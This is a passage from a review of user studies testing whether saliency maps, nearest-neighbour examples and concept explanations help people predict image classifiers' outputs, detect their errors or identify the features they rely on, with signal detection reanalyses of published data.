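For example, the network relied on the setting when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain" although the room had no curtain. In both experiments, accuracy fell significantly for errors of this kind and for look-alikes. Look-alikes were so common that they account for almost the whole net fall in the second experiment.

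### Why accuracy fell

Shen and Huang offer three explanations: the maps may not capture the network's behaviour well enough, a saliency map may be the wrong format, or attribution methods may work badly on the pictures the classifier gets wrong.

In both experiments, accuracy was slightly higher with the maps when the network had used part of the object or picked another object. For these errors, it helps to know which part of the picture the network used. Maps that were poor in general, or poor on all misclassified pictures, should not have helped with any type of error. However, none of the increases, which ranged from 1 to 6 points, was statistically significant, so they are only weak evidence that the maps were not that poor. A control condition with random maps would have been a better test. If random maps had lowered accuracy just as much, the content of the real maps could not explain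 the drop.

The format explanation fits the look-alike classes. If a network mistakes one breed of dog for another, a map that marks the dog adds nothing, as with the foxes in Colin and colleagues' study. *Perception Visualization* (Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi, 2022) tested a different format. The researchers trained a second network to reconstruct a photograph from the classifier's internal representation of it, and displayed the reconstruction only where Grad-CAM marked the picture. In one example, the classifier had labelled a neon sign as a television, and the reconstruction resembled a television screen.

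Of 98 people, mostly graduate students taking machine-learning subjects, 58 saw Grad-CAM maps and 40 saw blurry reconstructions of what the network had extracted from the marked region. They guessed the classifier's label for 30 photographs, without knowing which 14 it had misclassified. People who saw Grad-CAM maps guessed correctly on 95.9 percent of the photographs that the classifier got right and 8.3 percent of those it got wrong. People who saw reconstructions guessed correctly on 75.5 and 35.0 percent. The reconstructions therefore helped people guess the classifier's mistakes, but their blurriness led to about as many extra wrong guesses on the other photographs. Over all 30, people were right 55 percent of the time with Grad-CAM and 57 percent with reconstructions. If the classifier were right nine times out of ten, the same rates would put Grad-CAM well ahead.

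A better format might therefore have helped Shen and Huang's workers, but a map that adds nothing shouldn't lower accuracy by 18 points. The maps more likely interfered with an easy strategy. Giulivi and colleagues included the objects actually present among the answer options, and people who saw Grad-CAM maps chose those instead of the classifier's mistake. Shen and Huang's workers knew that the classifier had mislabeled the image, and the correct label wasn't on their list, so they only had to find the option that looked most like the photograph. With four random alternatives, there was usually just one candidate. This strategy requires no knowledge of the network and works particularly well for look-alikes, where people without maps scored 84 percent.

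Workers with maps had five extra pictures to interpret for 5 cents, and three of those pictures hid at least half of the photograph. Anyone who tried to guess the label from the visible fragments, instead of comparing the whole photograph with the options, would do worse. Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing all the maps together may have made each less effective. Their results are good evidence that this display made the guessing task harder, but weaker evidence that saliency maps impair people's understanding of a network, because the workers who did better without maps hardly needed to understand it.

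### Recognisable regions and the model's reasons

In a review of such studies, Müller found that attribution methods differ most clearly when people have to classify the highlighted regions. This is unsurprising, since participants have little else to go on. But these tasks separate the methods by whether people can recognise what a region shows, and an easily recognised region may have nothing to do with the model's decision.

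The best demonstration comes from the drawings in the study by Müller and colleagues. People made them by marking what mattered to them, so the drawings contain no information about the ResNet. Yet participants made errors on 7.8 percent of trials with the drawings, compared with 12.0 percent for Grad-CAM and 14.4 percent for XRAI. A low error rate therefore doesn't show that a region explains the network well.

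The opposite case is the classifier that labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow. A faithful map leaves only a white patch visible, and nobody could name either animal from it. Grad-CAM's lighthouse maps may be a similar case. If the ResNet relied on the base of the tower, Grad-CAM correctly showed it, yet the 15 percent of errors still count against the method.

Recognisability is still worth measuring when a map is meant to show someone where to look. Müller and colleagues suggest that maps may help people classify pictures where the decisive area is hard to find, such as a small fault in a product. Here it matters little whether the map also shows how the network reached its answer.

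## Judging whether a shown prediction is correct

People who use a classifier normally see its answer and decide whether to rely on it. Experimenters reproduce this by showing participants the input, the model's prediction and perhaps a saliency map, and asking whether the prediction is correct. This task is closer to real use than guessing the model's output. However, the obvious score, the percentage of participants' answers that are right, can rise even when their judgement has become worse.

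### Why accuracy misleads

A participant can be right by accepting a correct prediction or by rejecting a wrong one. Accuracy counts both, so it depends on what share of the predictions are correct. Suppose saliency maps make people more willing to accept predictions in general, so that they accept 90 percent of the correct ones, up from 80, and 60 percent of the wrong ones, up from 40.

| Imaginary study | Without maps | With maps |
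|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40% | 60% |
| Accuracy if 80% of predictions are correct | 76% | 80% |
| Accuracy if 50% of predictions are correct | 70% | 65% |
| Discrimination, $d'$ | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Acceptance bias, $c$ | −0.29 | −0.77 |

The same change in behaviour appears as a 4-point gain in accuracy in one study and a 5-point loss in the other. At these rates, maps raise accuracy whenever more than two-thirds of the predictions are correct. A participant who accepted every prediction without looking would score 80 percent in the first study.

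Signal detection theory separates the two things that accuracy mixes. It assumes that each prediction gives the participant some overall impression of being right, and that the participant accepts it if the impression is stronger than a threshold. Correct predictions make a stronger impression on average, but the two distributions overlap. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between their averages in units of their spread. Acceptance bias, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the standard formulas. If $H$ is the share of correct predictions that the participant accepts and $F$ is the share of wrong ones, then

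$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(z(H) + z(F)\big).$$

The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.8) = 0.842$ and $z(0.4) = -0.253$. Without maps, $d'$ is therefore 0.842 + 0.253, about 1.10. A $d'$ of 0 means that a person accepts correct and wrong predictions equally often, and a negative $c$ means that a person tends to accept predictions.

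In the imaginary study, the maps lowered discrimination slightly and shifted the threshold a lot. With the best possible threshold on an even mix of correct and wrong predictions, the group without maps would have scored 71 percent and the group with maps 70 percent. Most of the fall from 70 to 65 percent therefore comes from participants being too ready to call a prediction correct.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to people who must spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. Treating errors, rather than correct outputs, as the signal leaves $d'$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $c$. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) shows why it is useful to measure $d'$ and $c$ separately. After analysts trained on 50 AI-generated images and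 only seven real ones, their $d'$ rose by 0.36, while the small shift in $c$ was not significant. Accuracy on AI-generated images alone could not have distinguished this improvement from a greater tendency to answer "AI".

The two main studies of saliency maps with this design do not report $d'$. Both give acceptance rates from which it can be calculated.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, asked 320 online participants whether a ResNet-34 classifier had labelled images correctly. About half judged labels for ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged labels for images from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds that most people cannot tell apart.

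Everyone saw the photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, a percentage. One group in each half saw nothing more. The others also saw one of four things:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation, the method that Shen and Huang called ExtremalPerturb;
- a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object and takes no account of the classifier, which makes it a control map;
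- the three training photographs of the predicted class that the classifier represented most similarly to the test photograph, called nearest neighbours.

After a pilot study, the researchers dropped three other attribution methods, including the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, because their maps looked too noisy to be useful.

Participants answered five practice questions with feedback, then 40 more, ten of which were easy attention checks. Before each question, they read a definition of the predicted class and saw three typical photographs of it. The confidence-only group got these too, so the nearest neighbours' only advantage was that they resembled the test photograph.

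Each dataset had 450 test images. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 wrongly. The other 150 were adversarial images, whose pixels the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. The right answer was therefore "no" for two-thirds of the images, so a participant who always said no would have scored about 67 percent.

The table gives each group's accuracy. The adversarial figures are approximate because they come from subtracting the natural-image results from the overall averages. The subtraction reproduces the only adversarial score given in the paper's text, 75.07 percent for nearest neighbours on ImageNet.

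| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, all | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 71% | 61.7% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 70% | 60.6% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 75% | 56.7% | 59% |
| Control map | 72.1% | 72% | 61.7% | 67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 75% | 57.2% | 58% |

On ImageNet, people who saw nearest neighbours did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or the control map, and the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly from one another. On the dog images, people who saw nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence. The paper concludes that visual explanations hurt on this task, although the drop for Grad-CAM was only 1 point and not significant. Every group also scored below the 67 percent they would have got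 by always answering no.

### Acceptance and discrimination in the same data

On natural images, half of the predictions were correct, and Nguyen and colleagues report accuracy on the correct and wrong ones separately. Their figures give these acceptance rates and values of $d'$:

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet: correct / wrong accepted | $d'$ | Dogs: correct / wrong accepted | $d'$ |
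|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 85.6% / 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% / 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% / 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% / 60.5% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% / 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% / 67.5% | 0.35 |
| Control map | 83.8% / 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% / 53.8% | 0.46 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% / 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% / 67.0% | 0.39 |

Each percentage is based on about 300 answers, so the standard error of a difference in $d'$ between two groups is roughly 0.16, or more if some participants were consistently better than others. Every group's $d'$ is within two standard errors of the confidence-only group's. The data don't show that Grad-CAM improves discrimination, though they can't rule out a small improvement.

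The shift in acceptance is clearer on the dogs. People who saw nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation accepted 67 percent of the wrong labels, compared with 58 percent for people who saw neither. Nguyen and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that both look like support for the label. A heatmap often covers a large part of the dog without showing which feature separates the breeds, and the nearest training photographs may show a breed almost identical to the right one.

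For everyday objects, similar photographs can expose a mistake. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater, a colourful bird, as a lorikeet. The lorikeets in the most similar photographs had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, which gave participants a reason to reject the label. Grad-CAM's heatmap only highlighted the bird, which heatmaps often did whether the classifier was right or wrong.

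### A different mix of images reverses the ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well each group of participants would do on the original datasets, where most predictions are correct. They had sampled natural images at three levels of difficulty. Easy images were those the classifier got right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, hard images were those it got wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and medium images had confidence near 50 percent. For the estimate, they weighted the results at each level by how common such images are in the datasets.

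For the dogs, this reweighting moved nearest neighbours from second-worst to best, at 82.9 percent. The participants' answers on natural images were the same, but correct predictions made with high confidence now had 71 percent of the weight. People shown nearest neighbours accepted 97 percent of those predictions, compared with 87 percent for people shown the confidence score alone. They also accepted more of the easy wrong predictions (44 percent compared with 33), but these had only about 3 percent of the weight. Part of the gain may be real, because $d'$ on the easy images was higher with nearest neighbours (about 2.1 compared with 1.6). However, that difference is based on about 100 answers of each kind, and discrimination was lower with nearest neighbours on the medium and hard images.

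On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8 percent accuracy after weighting, and those in the best heatmap group, Grad-CAM, reached 88.8 percent. This 4-point gain is the study's best evidence for attribution maps, but it is weak. Easy images carry three-quarters of the weight, and on those the classifier got right, the percentages correspond to eight mistakes in 103 answers without a map and two in 101 with Grad-CAM. This difference of six answers could account for most of the gain. People shown a control map, which contained no information about the classifier, also gained at least half as much.

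### People compared with the classifier alone

A program can judge predictions without human help by accepting those where the classifier's confidence is above a threshold and rejecting the rest. With the best thresholds, 55 percent for ImageNet and 50 percent for the dogs, this method was right for 80.8 percent of the ImageNet images and 81.1 percent of the dog images. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people working with the classifier did better than the classifier alone on ImageNet. On the dogs, only people shown nearest neighbours did better.

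The comparison favours the people because the program was scored on a different set of images. Its scores cover nearly all the images, but the participants never saw those with confidence between 30 and 40 percent or between 60 and 80 percent. On the images that count towards the participants' scores, the program is by definition right on every easy image and wrong on every hard one. If it is right on half of the medium ones, it would score about 84 percent on both datasets. People with the confidence score alone would then only match it on ImageNet, and people with nearest neighbours would fall slightly behind it on the dogs.

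The paper assumes that the program is right 0 percent of the time on adversarial images. This is too low, because the researchers split these images into easy, medium and hard in the same way. The classifier's confidence on the easy third would be below 30 percent, so the program would correctly reject all of them.

The 11 expert participants were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. Five used Grad-CAM and six used nearest neighbours, each on 30 ImageNet images.

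| | Natural images | Adversarial images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with Grad-CAM | 70 of 104 (67%) | 32 of 46 (70%) | 68.0% |
| Experts with nearest neighbours | 91 of 116 (78%) | 47 of 64 (73%) | 76.7% |

These results agree with those of the online participants, but five people are too few for a reliable average, and individual scores in the Grad-CAM group varied widely. No experts worked with the confidence score alone, so the comparison can't show whether Grad-CAM helped them, hurt them or made no difference.

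Nguyen and colleagues also checked whether participants did better when a heatmap was in the right place. Their measures included the pointing game, which counts a heatmap as correct if its strongest point falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. The correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in all other cases. The researchers used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so participants were accurate whenever they accepted the label. The weak correlations therefore show that a well-placed heatmap hardly made people more willing to accept a correct label. They don't show whether a badly placed one helps people catch an error.

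### Agreeing with an unnamed prediction

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, removed most of the information participants could use besides the explanation. They gave no confidence scores and hid the class names, so nobody could reject "lorikeet" by knowing what a lorikeet looks like. They ran 19 studies of 50 online workers each, mostly with photographs of 200 bird species and partly with ImageNet.

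Two of the four methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps. Grad-CAM was applied to a ResNet-50. BagNet is a network that scores small patches of a photograph separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows exactly how it reached each class score. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree instead match regions of the photograph to small pieces of training photographs, called prototypes. ProtoPNet adds up the matches, while ProtoTree uses them to answer a series of yes-or-no questions.

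In the agreement task, participants saw ten photographs, each with one explanation, and rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that the prediction was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong. In the table, acceptance means either of the top two ratings. The last column comes from a second version of the task, in which participants also saw three photographs of the predicted class.

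| Method and pictures | Correct accepted | Wrong accepted | $d'$ | $d'$ with example photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | not tested |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | 0.56 |

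Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions under every method. Each percentage is based on 250 answers, so a $d'$ below about 0.23 could easily be due to chance. Grad-CAM on birds, ProtoTree, and BagNet on ImageNet all fall below that level. Adding example photographs improved discrimination in all four tests, which is consistent with the success of nearest neighbours on ImageNet. Participants may have compared the photographs without using the heatmap. A group given the examples but no heatmap would have shown whether they did.

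Kim and colleagues describe the high acceptance of wrong predictions as confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even when the model is wrong. But their study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the high acceptance. Participants may have already believed that such systems are usually right. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, people without any map also accepted 62 percent of the natural ImageNet predictions and 67 percent of the dog labels, although only half were correct. Grad-CAM raised both figures by about 2 points, and the control map slightly lowered them.

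Two experiments from 2026 did include this comparison, but with written explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed a model's prediction significantly more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it appeared alone. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction first and then an explanation. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, but their accuracy did not change significantly (49.8 percent before and 48.8 percent after). Written explanations can therefore make people more willing to rely on a prediction or more confident in their answers, but heatmaps may not have the same effects.

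### Choosing between four maps

Kim and colleagues used a second task, the distinction task, as their main test. Participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, one for each of four unnamed classes, and chose the one they thought was for the correct class. The four classes were the network's highest-scoring ones when its prediction was correct, and its top three plus the true class when it was wrong. Random guessing would be correct 25 percent of the time. In the heatmap studies, participants also had to identify the class the network had predicted.

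| Method and pictures | Found the true class: network right / wrong | Found the network's choice: network right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% / 26.4% | 69.2% / 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% / 32.0% | 50.4% / 30.0% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% / 30.0% | 48.0% / 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% / 26.0% | 46.8% / 34.0% |

ProtoPNet scored 54.5 percent and ProtoTree 33.8 percent, both tested only on birds that the network classified correctly. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the study hid the strength of each match and separated the prototypes by class, which is not how such networks decide. The ProtoTree task also differed in that participants answered the last two questions of the tree themselves.

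With Grad-CAM on bird images, participants identified the true class 71 percent of the time when the network was right, but barely more often than chance when it was wrong. Even when it was wrong, more than half could tell which class it had predicted. The maps helped them identify the network's prediction but not recognise that it was mistaken. Anyone who always picks the class the network predicted will score 100 percent on its correct predictions and 0 on its errors, so a high score on correct predictions alone is not evidence that people can catch mistakes.

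People may have identified the model's top class by picking the brightest heatmap. The researchers scaled the four heatmaps together to preserve differences in intensity, so a class with a higher score tends to have a stronger map. BagNet's heatmaps are completely faithful, and the network always chooses the class whose heatmap has the largest total. Participants could therefore have solved every BagNet item by judging which map had the most red, yet they were right at most half the time.

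Kim and colleagues compared all their results with chance, arguing that, without class names, a condition without explanations would contain no relevant information. This is true of the distinction task, where the four options share one photograph and a person without maps could only guess. But in the agreement task, a participant who sees that the bird is blurred or half hidden can suspect that the network got it wrong, and so beat 50 percent without a map.

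Even in the distinction task, beating chance does not show that the heatmap adds anything to what users normally see, which is the class name and often a confidence score. If people could identify the network's top-scoring class just as well from four class scores as from four heatmaps, accuracy above the 25 percent expected by chance would not be evidence that heatmaps help. Showing that they help requires a control group that sees no map, like the confidence-only group in the study by Nguyen and colleagues.

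### Whether maps contain information about errors

People may fail to find errors with a saliency map because they misread it or because the map contains nothing that distinguishes errors from correct predictions. A computer can test the second possibility without participants. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested it on 303,768 decisions from each of two networks, where each decision was whether a chest X-ray showed one finding, such as an enlarged heart.

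One network was convolutional and the other was a vision transformer, a newer design that compares patches of the image with each other. Both were trained on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Chapagai and colleagues tested them on other patients there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66 percent of the findings that the networks reported were false alarms, so there were many errors to detect.

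The researchers reduced each map to one number, anatomical enrichment, which is the share of the map's total attribution that falls on the chest divided by the share of the picture that the chest occupies. If the chest fills 60 percent of the picture and receives 90 percent of the attribution, enrichment is 1.5. A value of 1 means the chest receives attribution in proportion to its area. Attribution outside the chest is meant to be a warning.

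Error detection was measured by the area under the curve, the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For reported findings, the network's confidence, measured as the distance of its output from the decision threshold, had an area of 0.61 to 0.69. Grad-CAM enrichment stayed between 0.48 and 0.54, except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where it reached 0.62.

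The main test was whether enrichment improves error detection beyond using confidence alone. The researchers fitted one error detector with enrichment and one without, using half of the test patients at the training hospital, and compared them on all other patients. For reported findings, adding enrichment changed the area under the curve by between −0.023 and +0.005. For findings the network had not reported, where an error is a missed disease, the largest gain was 0.008. Allowing for sampling error, a gain above 0.011 is unlikely for either network at any site.

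The loss of 0.023 came from the convolutional network in Hanoi. At the training hospital, after accounting for confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors, so the detector learned to treat them as a sign of error, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer. A person who had learned from experience at the first hospital which maps to trust could be misled in the same way at the second.

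The gain is small partly for a mathematical reason. In a convolutional network of this kind, the values in the Grad-CAM map, before the negative ones are removed, add up to the class score, apart from a constant. The map shows how the evidence behind the score is spread across the image, so its overall strength can't be an independent check on the decision. The location of the evidence is separate information, but even in a confident false alarm, the evidence is usually inside the chest.

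The limit of 0.011 applies only to this summary and to a detector calibrated at the training hospital. In an exploratory analysis, Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detectors with labelled cases from each new hospital. Enrichment then improved the detection of missed findings by up to 0.052 but still didn't help detect false alarms. The maps therefore contain some information about errors, but to use it, a reader would have to know how to interpret it at that hospital and inspect maps for diseases the network had not reported.

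Enrichment is also a crude measure because the region it uses covers the whole chest, so a map on the healthy lung can score the same as one on the diseased lung. For the convolutional network, fewer than 3 percent of the reported findings had a value below 1, so maps that strayed outside the chest were rare. A radiologist could become suspicious on seeing that a map marks a rib or a pacemaker, but enrichment would not detect this. The researchers also found that attribution methods often disagreed, but they did not test whether disagreement is a warning sign.

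The study had no human readers, so it can't show whether radiologists would find more errors with these maps, or fewer because a map centred on the chest looks reassuring. But its results make it hard to justify trusting a finding more because the heatmap is in the right part of the body. In Hanoi, 57 percent of the convolutional network's reported findings were false alarms. Keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50 percent.

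## Identifying important features when the right answer is known

To grade a participant's list of important features, an experimenter has to know which features the model uses. The lists in the cats and horses study couldn't be graded this way because nobody knew whether the network relied on the legs and tails that people named. Other researchers have either chosen a different standard for a correct answer or used a model whose important features they could determine.

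### Three marking keys

If a classifier labels a husky "wolf" because of the snow, a poor attribution method might still highlight the dog's face. A participant who then answers "the face" could be right or wrong, depending on the answer key.

If the answer is scored against the map itself, it is right, because the map marks the face. This scoring measures whether people can read a map, and it can be used even if the map consists of random numbers.

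If the answer key comes from human opinion, "the face" is probably a right answer too, since most people would tell a husky from a wolf by its face. Experimenters make this key by asking people to mark the important parts of a picture. They mostly use it to score saliency maps rather than participants, and a high score means that a map agrees with how people would do the task.

If the answer key lists the features the model depends on, the answer is wrong, because the classifier used the snow. Only this key tests whether participants have learned something true about the model. Experimenters can try to create a dependence by training the model on biased pictures, but the model may not learn the bias, so they also need to measure the dependence by changing a feature and recording what happens to the output.

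### Picture or caption

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a one-word caption written at the bottom. (This Kim is Doshi-Velez's co-author, not the Kim who led the HIVE study.) The networks could rely on either the image or the caption. The caption always matched the picture for one network, but for the others the researchers replaced some or all of the captions with random words, such as "rabbit" on a picture of a cab.

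A network trained on pictures with matching captions can learn to recognise the object, the caption or both. To find out which, the researchers tested all four networks on pictures without captions and took high accuracy as a sign that a network had used the picture. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture. For cucumbers, some relied on the caption, and the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable.

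Fifty crowd workers then tried to judge from saliency maps how much the picture and the caption mattered to a network. The maps were made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad for two of the networks, the one with matching captions and the one with only random captions. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

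Workers using the maps chose the right answer 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were "very confident" about as often when wrong as when right.

The results for separate conditions suggest that workers were not all guessing, even though the average was near 50 percent. Whenever one attribution method conveyed the right answer, the other did not. For cabs, workers judging the network with matching captions thought that the caption mattered more, which was wrong according to the answer key. Some maps therefore seem to have led people to the right answer and others to the wrong one, and a user with only one kind of map could not tell which it was doing.

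Kim and colleagues call their answer key an approximated ground truth, and the approximation is weakest for the network with matching captions. This network's good accuracy without captions shows that the picture was enough for it, but not that the picture contributed more than the caption when both were present, as they were in the maps that the workers saw. Workers who answered "caption" might therefore have been right. A stronger check would be to put the word "cucumber" on a picture of a cab and see whether the network predicted cucumber or cab.

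The right answer is much more certain for the network trained with random captions, because those captions could not improve its predictions. Yet for cabs, workers saw no difference in importance between the picture and the caption. This is the experiment's best evidence against the maps. It is still unclear whether the attribution methods wrongly marked the caption or the workers misjudged maps that were roughly correct.

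The paper's own method, TCAV, gives a number instead of a map. An analyst collects examples of a concept, such as captions, and finds the direction in the network's internal activations that separates them from other pictures. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for that class. TCAV scores closely matched the known right answer, but none of the workers saw them, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would understand them better than maps.

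*Visual-TCAV* (2024) repeated the comparison with taxis and cucumbers. Its judge was presumably a language model, because the paper includes the prompts and contrasts the experiment with the earlier one on human subjects. The judge identified the more important concept 71.7 percent of the time with Grad-CAM maps, 65.8 percent with Integrated Gradients and 98.3 percent with Visual-TCAV. But Visual-TCAV gives a number for each concept's contribution to each class, so the judge only had to compare two numbers. The high score shows that the numbers were correct, but is weak evidence of how hard the maps were to read.

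### Animals built from blocks

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) made a harder test in which the right answers were known more precisely. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and a Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. The researchers could also separately vary the animal's colour, block shape and posture, and the background.

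They planted two biases. Animals that were clearly Peekies mostly had cubic blocks, while clear Stretchies mostly had round ones. Colour was informative only when the legs were in an intermediate position and the class was otherwise random. In those cases, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Background and posture were unrelated to the class.

To find out which attributes the trained network used, the researchers changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the prediction reversed. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in the score changes that a straight-line relation with the attribute could explain. R² is near 1 if changing the attribute in one direction always moves the score the same way, and near 0 if the effect is erratic.

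The second measure, R², was needed to distinguish shape clearly from bending. Changing the blocks' shape reversed 3.9 percent of predictions, but bending the animal, which should have been irrelevant, reversed 3.6 percent. R² was 0.31 for shape and 0.00 for bending. A yes-or-no answer key needs a cutoff, and shape was close to it.

Participants had to say whether each of five attributes was relevant or irrelevant to the network. They held academic degrees, watched three tutorial videos and earned a bonus for correct answers. Each saw one of three displays:

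- a plain baseline of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted by the network's score from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy;
- counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered so that the network's score changes step by step;
- concepts, found much as in CRAFT, with five example pictures for each concept and the corresponding regions highlighted.

None of them saw a saliency map. The table gives the key and the share of correct answers from the 192 participants who remained after exclusions. In the key, the figures for posture are those for bending.

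| Attribute | Predictions reversed | R² | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of legs | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | 3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

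Overall, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted pictures (p = 0.44). They helped people find the legs and the colour bias, but they also changed the background very slightly, which some participants took as a sign that the background mattered.

People who saw concepts did far worse than guessing, and worse than the 60 percent they would have scored by calling everything relevant. Sixt and colleagues had expected trouble, because highlighting a region can't separate attributes that occupy the same place. One participant expected only the legs and spine to be marked but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The concepts may also have been poor, since each correlated only weakly with the network's score (between 0.21 and 0.34). The result is therefore a reason to be cautious about highlighting regions, but it doesn't show how well people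 would have done with saliency maps.

### Using the block animals to test maps

A study of saliency maps could use the 50 sorted pictures as its no-map control and show a second group the same pictures with maps. This is a demanding comparison, because the sorted pictures alone helped people find most of the relevant attributes. The animals are also unfamiliar, so participants can't rely on what they know about horses or wolves.

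Colour, shape and posture are all properties of the same blocks, so the test could also check the "where but not what" explanation from the husky and fox experiments. If that explanation is right, maps should help people rule out the background but not tell whether colour or shape matters.

The baseline, sorting the pictures, shows which attributes go together with a high score but not which ones cause it. Maps or counterfactuals might make up for this weakness. With sorted pictures, 93 percent of people called shape relevant and only 59 percent called colour relevant, although the network depended more on colour. Shape was easier to notice because it went together with leg position in most pictures. If the network had not used shape at all, the columns would have looked much the same, and most people would presumably still have called shape relevant.

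Judging by their written answers, many participants also assumed that a relevant attribute must fit every picture, so they dismissed colour if they saw even one blue Stretchy. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Someone reading saliency maps could make the same mistake when only some of the maps mark a feature, and 38 participants did expect the maps to highlight relevant features completely and consistently.

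### Which altered picture scores higher

Experimenters can also ask about one specific change, which avoids having to define "important". In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) showed participants two copies of a photograph with different parts blacked out and asked which copy the network, a VGGNet, would more confidently assign to the original class. In this form of counterfactual simulation, the researchers got the correct answer by running the network on both copies.

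Networks may react oddly to partly erased pictures. This casts doubt on the Deletion metric, but it isn't a problem here because the question is about the partly erased pictures themselves.

Sixty engineering students in three groups answered ten such questions, first without an explanation and then with one. One group saw Grad-CAM maps and another saw maps from I-GOS, a method based on Integrated Gradients. The third group saw the researchers' own display, a structured attention graph.

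A program builds the graph by dividing the photograph into 49 patches and searching for small combinations that alone give the network at least 90 percent of its original confidence. The graph shows three such combinations at the top. Below them are versions with more patches removed, each shown with the network's confidence. Participants could click either of the two answers to highlight the parts of the graph that shared patches with it.

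| Explanation | Mean correct answers out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| I-GOS | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 5.3 | 1.0 |

Guessing would give 5 correct answers, and with about 20 people in a group, neither kind of map clearly helped people do better than that. People with maps were about as confident when wrong as when right, as in the caption experiment, but people with graphs were more confident when right.

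Shitole and colleagues argue that a single map doesn't show that a network can often recognise a picture in more than one way. In their example, any one of three regions of a goldfinch photograph was enough for a confident answer. If either the head or the wing is enough, covering the head may hardly lower the score, even if the map marks the head most strongly. This also complicates any list of important features, because "the head" and "the wing" would both be correct answers, though neither would be necessary.

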